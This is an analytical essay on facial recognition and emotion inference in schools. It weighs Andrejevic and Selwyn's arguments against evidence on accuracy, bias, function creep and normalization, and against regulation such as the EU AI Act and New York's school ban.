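Another objection concerns what lawyers call the *forum internum*, a person's control over whether to disclose thoughts and beliefs. Selwyn and colleagues say that inference tries to bypass this control by reading feelings from outward signs. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the inferences have no scientific basis, because software cannot expose feelings it cannot read. The objection would become stronger if the software improved, but even inaccurate software can leave a pupil having to explain a feeling she never had.

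Students in the Chinese study could decide how to answer the question about pretending to take part. Xie and colleagues present their model as a quicker alternative to such questionnaires, but students assessed by camera would lose the choice of how, or whether, to answer.

Andrejevic and Selwyn also expected pupils to perform for the software, as some in China later did. Scoring rules like the benchmark's would make this easy, since a raised hand earns the top mark. Imitating the dimpled mouth in Andrejevic and Selwyn's example would be less reliable, because Grafsgaard and colleagues, whose work they cite, linked it with frustration as well as learning.

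These systems can still be useful without reading feelings correctly. D'Mello and Jensen describe an experiment in which 84 learners worked with a computer tutor, some with a version that responded to signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. Learners who knew little about the subject did better with that version in the second half-hour, but it was less effective for those who knew more. In another study, a dashboard showed teachers which students seemed bored or confused. The teachers could spend more effort on comprehension and less on discipline, and the students' boredom grew less over the semester.

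A school could get some of this benefit without filming anyone. One mathematics program inferred boredom, frustration, confusion and concentration from answers, hints and response times, and scored 0.632 to 0.678 on a measure similar to AUROC. Detectors that use faces can do better, but a school would need to show that the improvement justified filming children.

### Gender, race and age

Selwyn and colleagues go too far in claiming that software cannot accurately tell people's gender, race or age from their faces. The overstatement is clearest for age. In NIST's 2024 evaluation of age estimation, the best algorithm was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on a set of visa photographs, compared with 4.3 years for the best in 2014. Software with that margin of error can't reliably tell a pupil of 17 from one of 18, but it can easily tell a child of eight from an adult of 40.

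The accuracy of software that classifies gender depends heavily on whose face it is given. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which the chapter cites, tested three commercial systems. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The test counted an error when a system disagreed with the researchers' labels of "male" or "female", which cannot settle how a person identifies. Race poses a similar problem, because software can at best predict how onlookers would classify someone. If Selwyn and colleagues mean that no camera can detect identity, they are right, but then the problem lies in the categories, and better accuracy would not remove it.

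Andrejevic and Selwyn made that argument more carefully in 2019. They said that sorting pupils by race or gender would be discriminatory even if the software did it accurately, because it treats social categories as biological facts. They also said that it helps to revive discredited race science. This is a good objection to inference, and schools have little answer to it because they usually have these details on record already. It doesn't apply to face matching, and it shouldn't rule out labelling test photographs by sex or race, because testers need those labels to find unequal error rates. Girginova reports that the book proposes that facial recognition be "prevented from making claims to identify race and gender" (p. 188).

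### Whether bias can be fixed

Developers usually use "bias" to mean that a system makes more mistakes with one group than another. Their remedy is better data, and it often works. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the gender test after the first results became public, and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the three companies had cut their errors on darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Selwyn and colleagues cite Raji for the view that better data cannot correct every bias. That view is compatible with these improvements, because designers also decide what to predict, how to group people and what counts as success.

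More data may not make software better at inferring emotion, because the labels it learns from can be wrong. In a hypothetical school, two groups of 100 pupils each include ten who are bored. Observers judge the first group correctly, but in the second they mark 20 pupils as bored, the ten who are and ten who are not. Software that reproduces these labels exactly has an error rate of zero in both groups when tested against them, yet half the pupils it flags in the second group are not bored. A million more pictures labelled by the same observers would not correct this.

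Social harm depends on what people do with the software's labels. Suppose the labels are correct and the error rates equal, but staff offer help to bored pupils from one group and give detention to those from the other. Pupils would be treated unfairly even though nothing in the software needed correcting. Selwyn and colleagues make this point when they say that biased societies will produce biased outcomes, and Zucchetti Filho finds the same argument in the book (p. 135).

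They go too far in concluding that bias can never be fixed. Companies have reduced unequal error rates, which matters for a pupil whom the software would otherwise misjudge. Selwyn and colleagues themselves allow an exception for tools deliberately designed to produce more inclusive outcomes. But equal error rates are not enough to justify using the system in a school, and the error rates for emotion inference may rest on labels that nobody can verify.

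### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by citing such systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three problems Barrett and colleagues had identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

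Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rates, but not from written text. A school may not use biometric data to infer pupils' attention or interest. It may use eye-tracking in an online exam to see whether a student is looking at forbidden material, provided the software doesn't also infer anxiety. The ban doesn't cover software that only detects a smile, or a physical state such as fatigue, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

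The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. A system that helps an autistic student may qualify as medical, but general monitoring of stress or wellbeing does not. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a school could not use it to justify a system for preventing theft or cheating.

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, religion or sexual orientation, among other things. It doesn't mention gender or age. Developers can still label lawfully acquired datasets, which they need to do to test whether a system makes more errors for some groups than for others.

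Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, which include most state schools. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the ban on emotion inference in education unchanged.

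## Everyday use, normalization and the choice between regulation and prohibition

The EU's ban covers software that infers emotions, but schools can still match faces at a gate or a lunch till if they comply with data protection law. Andrejevic and Selwyn doubt that the uses that seem harmless will stay separate from the others. They worry about normalization, in which routine use makes a form of surveillance seem ordinary and acceptable.

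Their book assumes that facial recognition will become part of daily life. In the preface they reason that people who already let companies track their movements, messages and browsing are unlikely to object to having their faces tracked too. Selwyn and colleagues develop the point in the 2024 chapter with examples of facial recognition that cause little fuss, such as travellers boarding planes, casinos identifying big spenders at the door and students borrowing library books. But as more phones, cars and doorbells include the technology, it becomes harder to argue for banning or even limiting it. Girginova reports that the book warns of a "tyranny of convenience" (p. 156), in which organisations keep the technology because it handles so much data so quickly.

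Selwyn and colleagues borrow the term "luxury surveillance" from Chris Gilliard and David Golumbia, who use it for tracking that middle-class people buy for themselves and that authorities impose on others. A parent may dislike cameras in her child's school, but Selwyn and colleagues think that unlocking her phone with her face every morning undermines her objection.

In their 2020 article, Andrejevic and Selwyn worry that schools will speed up the normalization of facial recognition. They borrow Luke Stark's idea of a "facial privacy loss leader". A loss leader is something a shop sells cheaply to attract customers, and a face-operated lunch till might similarly get families used to machines that identify them.

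The evidence that everyday use leads people to accept facial recognition more widely is mixed. More than two dozen US municipalities banned government use of one-to-many facial recognition in the early 2020s, when unlocking a phone by face was already common, and New York banned the technology in schools in 2023. Officials apparently distinguished between unlocking a phone and police surveillance. But the municipal bans applied to government, and Selwyn and colleagues note that private companies kept using the technology for security and marketing. Asking the same parents for their views before and after a school introduced face payment would be a better test, but Andrejevic and Selwyn cite no such survey.

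### From attendance to lunch to expressions

Andrejevic calls one part of the process the "cascading logic of automation". Suppose a school with 1,000 pupils installs cameras that take the register in five lessons a day. The cameras produce 5,000 attendance records a day, too many for a deputy head to read, so the school adds software to pick out worrying patterns. The next step is to let the software act on them, for instance by writing to parents, without anyone at the school deciding whether a particular absence matters. Andrejevic and Selwyn warn of "social de-skilling", in which staff get worse at recognising what pupils need.

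Function creep is a related process, in which a school finds new purposes for a system it already has. Andrejevic and Selwyn give the example of a system that expands from attendance to lunch payment to expression recognition. Adding lunch payment is easy because the school has already enrolled everybody and can use the same face templates at the till. Adding expression recognition is harder than they suggest. The templates do not help detect boredom, so the school has to buy a different program and can reuse only the cameras, if they are in the right place.

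Students at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China could collect pre-ordered meals by facing a camera for two seconds. The school added this feature because some students forgot or lost their canteen cards, according to CGTN's *Scan your face and get meals at school canteen*. South China Morning Post's *High school uses facial recognition cameras to see if students are dozing* reports that the school also used facial recognition for vending machines and library loans, and later to monitor attention in class. The classroom system sorted behaviour into six categories, including reading, raising hands and lying on the desk, and identified seven facial expressions, according to Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019). SHINE's *Campus facial detection* describes a campus management system at the school that also helped with attendance and dormitory security.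 The school said that it kept patterns of behaviour but no video.

The order of events fits the prediction, but it does not show that paying by face led to expression scoring. A head teacher who liked technology might have bought both anyway. The classroom cameras hung above the blackboards, so the school had not just reused the canteen's cameras.

Moscow is a clearer case of function creep, because the authorities turned the same network on new targets. Selwyn and colleagues describe how the city introduced facial recognition cameras in the name of visitor safety at the 2018 World Cup, then used them to help enforce Covid quarantine, and later to identify anti-war protesters. The network has over 175,000 cameras. Once a system can identify people, using it for a new purpose may only require a new list of stored faces. School staff could likewise add a parent who complains to a watch list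 as easily as they could add a sex offender.

To find out whether one use causes the next, researchers would need to compare similar schools. Suppose 30 of 100 schools with face payment later add classroom monitoring, and 20 of 100 schools that kept swipe cards do too. Face payment would explain only about ten of the 30, and fewer if the schools that chose it were already keener on technology. Knowing whether the second system reused the first one's face templates or cameras would also help.

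Some schools did stop at the first use. The Skellefteå trial only recorded attendance, and the systems that the ICO examined in North Ayrshire and at Chelmer Valley were used only for school lunches. But regulators intervened in all three places. These cases show that the law can stop facial recognition from spreading to further uses, but they are weak evidence of what the schools would have done otherwise. Chelmer Valley could become a real test, now that it has corrected its consent procedure.

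Other authorities announce several purposes at once. InternetLab (2023), a Brazilian research centre, reports that authorities in Brazil have justified facial recognition in schools by the need to keep accurate registers, manage social programmes and stop students leaving without permission. It considers these aims legitimate but doubts that the technology achieves them. Karnataka likewise combined attendance with checks on free school meals. A rule against function creep would do little here, because the authorities declared the extra purposes openly. Privacy International's *UN expert recommends ban on facial recognition in schools* reports that 1,667 schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná have adopted facial recognition and that trials of emotion inference are also under way there.

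### Surveillance that people stop noticing

The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell but the prisoners could not see the guard. They would behave because he might be watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model for how modern institutions discipline people.

Girginova explains that Andrejevic and Selwyn's book departs from this model. In their view, facial recognition works best when people forget about it, because they then behave without inhibition. An operator doesn't need to make them nervous to control them, and can instead act on what the cameras record, for example by locking a door or changing a price. Selwyn and colleagues describe "pattern of life analysis", in which cameras track everyone in range and software learns, without using anyone's name, which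 movements tend to come before a purchase, a fight or a crime.

This account is hard to reconcile with the 2020 article, in which Andrejevic and Selwyn expected the cameras to make pupils more cautious, because pupils cannot be inhibited by cameras they have forgotten. Both predictions could still come true if pupils are wary of a new system at first and later get used to it.

Reports from China show that some students are wary of the cameras, but not that students forget about them. One Hangzhou student who used to nap in class told the South China Morning Post that he felt "a pair of mystery eyes" was always watching, as Bentham intended his prisoners to feel. Caixin Global contrasts the Hangzhou students with a class at another school, where most pupils did not know that a camera made by Hanwang was monitoring them and so could not have grown used to it. To find habituation, researchers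 would have to follow the same pupils for a year or two after the cameras were installed. Pupils are unlikely to stop noticing a lunch till in any case, since it works only when they face it.

### The child as a selling point

Companies want facial recognition to seem ordinary and benign. For *‘Ethical biometrics’ and the face of the child* (2021), O’Neill, Smith and colleagues, including Andrejevic and Selwyn, studied how the industry talks about its products. They attended seven trade events between July 2020 and July 2021 and interviewed leading people in the business. They found that companies were well aware of criticism over race and wanted the public to associate the technology with looking after vulnerable people, above all children, instead of with policing.

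Companies promoted facial recognition for uses such as auditing food aid, catching under-age gamblers in Australia, and detecting adults at the US border who allegedly pass off a child as part of their family. The border example barely fits the idea of care, since its purpose is to catch the adults.

In the journal article that followed, O'Neill, Selwyn and Smith argue that the industry presents the child as "both innocent and recalcitrant". The child's innocence gives the industry a reason to install the cameras. The child is recalcitrant because their face changes so fast that software has difficulty recognizing it. This gives companies a reason to keep improving their algorithms, which they can then use on everyone else.

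None of the three examples comes from a school, and a trade-show talk shows how a company pitches its product but not what persuades a head teacher to buy it. The study is more useful as a warning that a company that can point to a hungry or missing child can easily answer general criticism, even if most of its sales are for something else.

### Three paths, and what the authors ask for

The book's epilogue sets out three possible futures. The first is the path of least resistance, in which companies and governments carry on and everyone else adapts. The second is complete prohibition of the technology, and the third would let its use continue under strong and open scrutiny.

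Andrejevic and Selwyn's demands mostly belong to the third path. Girginova reports that they want an end to software that claims to identify race and gender, algorithms that are open to scrutiny, and an industry that does not hoard data for speculative future uses as internet companies do (p. 188). Zucchetti Filho adds regular tests of bias and accuracy by independent regulators, and access to information about deployments for oversight bodies and civil society groups. Few of these measures would be needed if a government prohibited facial recognition.

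The two reviewers nevertheless read the book differently. Girginova sees it as a case against an "ultimately oppressive technology" and thinks it shows that the technology should not be part of an inevitable future. Zucchetti Filho, a legal scholar who works on facial recognition in Brazil, thinks Andrejevic and Selwyn want conversations between computer scientists, policymakers and civil society that would lead to safer development and use. The book supports both readings, since its fifth chapter presents the technology as inherently harmful and its epilogue proposes better rules. These positions are hard to combine. If nobody can fix facial recognition, which Zucchetti Filho says is also Andrejevic and Selwyn's view, a government could use independent tests to decide when to withdraw a system, but the tests could never make one acceptable.

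In the 2024 chapter, Selwyn and colleagues doubt that general bans on facial recognition are feasible, even with enough political and public support. They cite the industry's argument that nobody can "dis-invent" the technology, and add that it is profitable, that it is becoming a standard option on security cameras, and that police use it even where no rules exist. They want the law to set boundaries on its use and to consider the liability of anyone who collects or analyses facial data. They would also prohibit re-use of the data without the individual's authorisation. A school that had enrolled pupils in facial recognition for lunch would then have to ask again before using their templates for the register. This would slow function creep, although pupils might find it as hard to refuse the second time as the first.

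Hartzog and Selinger go further and call for a ban before the systems become "too entrenched in our lives". Stark would shut the technology down in all but the most controlled circumstances, though he concedes that it might help visually impaired people. Selwyn and colleagues also fear entrenchment, but they think much of it has already happened, so they draw nearly the opposite practical conclusion.

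Andrejevic and Selwyn come closer to supporting prohibition when they write about schools. In the 2020 article, they write that "a strong case can be made" that the harm automated sorting does to pupils outweighs any gain in efficiency. They end by asking whether educators can realistically reshape the technology for better purposes or should not use it in any form, but they don't demand a ban. Their later doubts about the feasibility of a ban also apply less to schools than to society at large, because a government can prohibit a known set of institutions, many of which it funds, from buying facial recognition without having to dis-invent the technology.

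### New York's ban and the United Nations recommendation

New York has banned facial recognition in schools. Cameras with the technology went up at Lockport High School in July 2018, as a photograph in Newsday (2023) shows. Parents went to court, and the state imposed a moratorium in 2020, according to American School & University's *New York state bans use of facial recognition technology in schools* (2023). The moratorium covered nearly all biometric technology in public, private and charter schools, and state law required officials to produce a report before the education commissioner could lift it.

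The report came out in August 2023, and on 27 September the commissioner, Betty Rosa, prohibited schools from buying or using facial recognition until a later order replaces hers. The New York State Education Department (2023) said that the software might produce more false positives for several groups, including children and people of colour, and that schools could use it without parental consent. It also found little information about real cases where the technology had helped prevent violence. Schools may choose other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The trade body for security companies therefore reported the order under the headline *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023). Privacy International still listed the ban on facial recognition in November 2026.

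Rosa wrote that the claimed benefits did not outweigh the concerns "at this time", so she could still change her mind, and better algorithms could weaken the concern about false positives. Andrejevic and Selwyn warn in the book that bans based on bias can encourage companies to develop facial recognition further, since a system without bias might then seem acceptable. Most of their own objections to its use in schools would still apply if it were perfectly accurate.

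Farida Shaheed, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, went further than New York and recommended, in a report on academic freedom, that states ban facial recognition from educational institutions, including universities. Shaheed argues that education depends on trust, that schools and universities must be safe places for free expression, and that people can take camera images out of context to harass teachers and students. She presented the report in June, according to the United Nations (2024) record of the session, although Privacy International dates the recommendation to November 2024. Special rapporteurs' recommendations do not bind states. Her reasons concern surveillance in general, and they apply much more to classroom cameras than to a lunch till that takes one picture of a willing pupil.

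Privacy International's briefing likewise urges states to ban facial recognition in education and urges schools to stop using it now. The group's argument about stolen data applies to paying for school lunches by facial recognition, because a child cannot easily change her face, whereas a school can replace a lost card or a leaked password.

Since 2025, the EU has banned emotion inference in schools and England's guidance has come to advise against live facial recognition there, while Karnataka has made facial recognition compulsory for taking attendance. In the United States, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would prohibit federal agencies from using facial recognition (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). The agencies would need explicit authorisation from Congress to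 use biometric systems (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). An earlier version failed, and Andrejevic and Selwyn note in the book that it had no support from industry. School districts are not federal agencies, so the new bill would probably not affect them.

### The case against a school ban

Facial recognition does some good. In the preface to the book, Andrejevic and Selwyn mention Mao Yin, a man whom Chinese authorities reunited with his parents in 2020, 32 years after he was kidnapped. The police had created a picture of how he might look as an adult and searched for matches. Selwyn and colleagues also mention its use in identifying disaster victims and people who have lost their documents. These are strong reasons not to ban the technology everywhere, but they have little bearing on schools, where almost none of this happens. A law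 banning it in schools could exempt an app that helped a blind pupil recognise her classmates.

New York's state association of school boards objected to the 2020 law, according to the Security Industry Association. Bob Vecchio, who led an association of boards on Long Island, told Newsday that he agreed with many of the state's concerns, but that security decisions should be local because needs differ between districts and even between buildings. That argument is good for locks and guards but weaker for facial recognition, because an algorithm's tendency to confuse children's faces doesn't depend on which district buys it. Attacks are also too rare for one district to learn whether the cameras prevent them.

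Local boards may not represent local opinion. New York State's report found that school staff, parents and others were "overwhelmingly against" biometric technology in schools, according to StateScoop's *New York bans facial recognition tech in schools*. But people who respond to consultations tend to have strong views, and in Selwyn's Australian survey more people supported facial recognition in schools than opposed it.

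A more moderate alternative to a ban is to judge each system on its merits, as under English guidance. This would allow a careful school to use facial recognition if it offered pupils a genuine choice. But it relies on schools to know the rules and follow them, which Chelmer Valley at first did not. A ban is easier to understand and enforce, and a school would lose very little if it couldn't use facial recognition for lunch payments, because a swipe card does the same job.

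A ban on facial recognition may also be too narrow. Selwyn and colleagues suggest that the technology could be a passing phase, because developers are already interested in recognising people by gait, voice or heartbeat. New York's order treats the risks of identification by gait or voice as unknown, since schools there rarely or never use it, and lets schools decide whether to adopt it. A New York school could therefore track pupils along a corridor by the way they walk, once it had considered the four points in the order.
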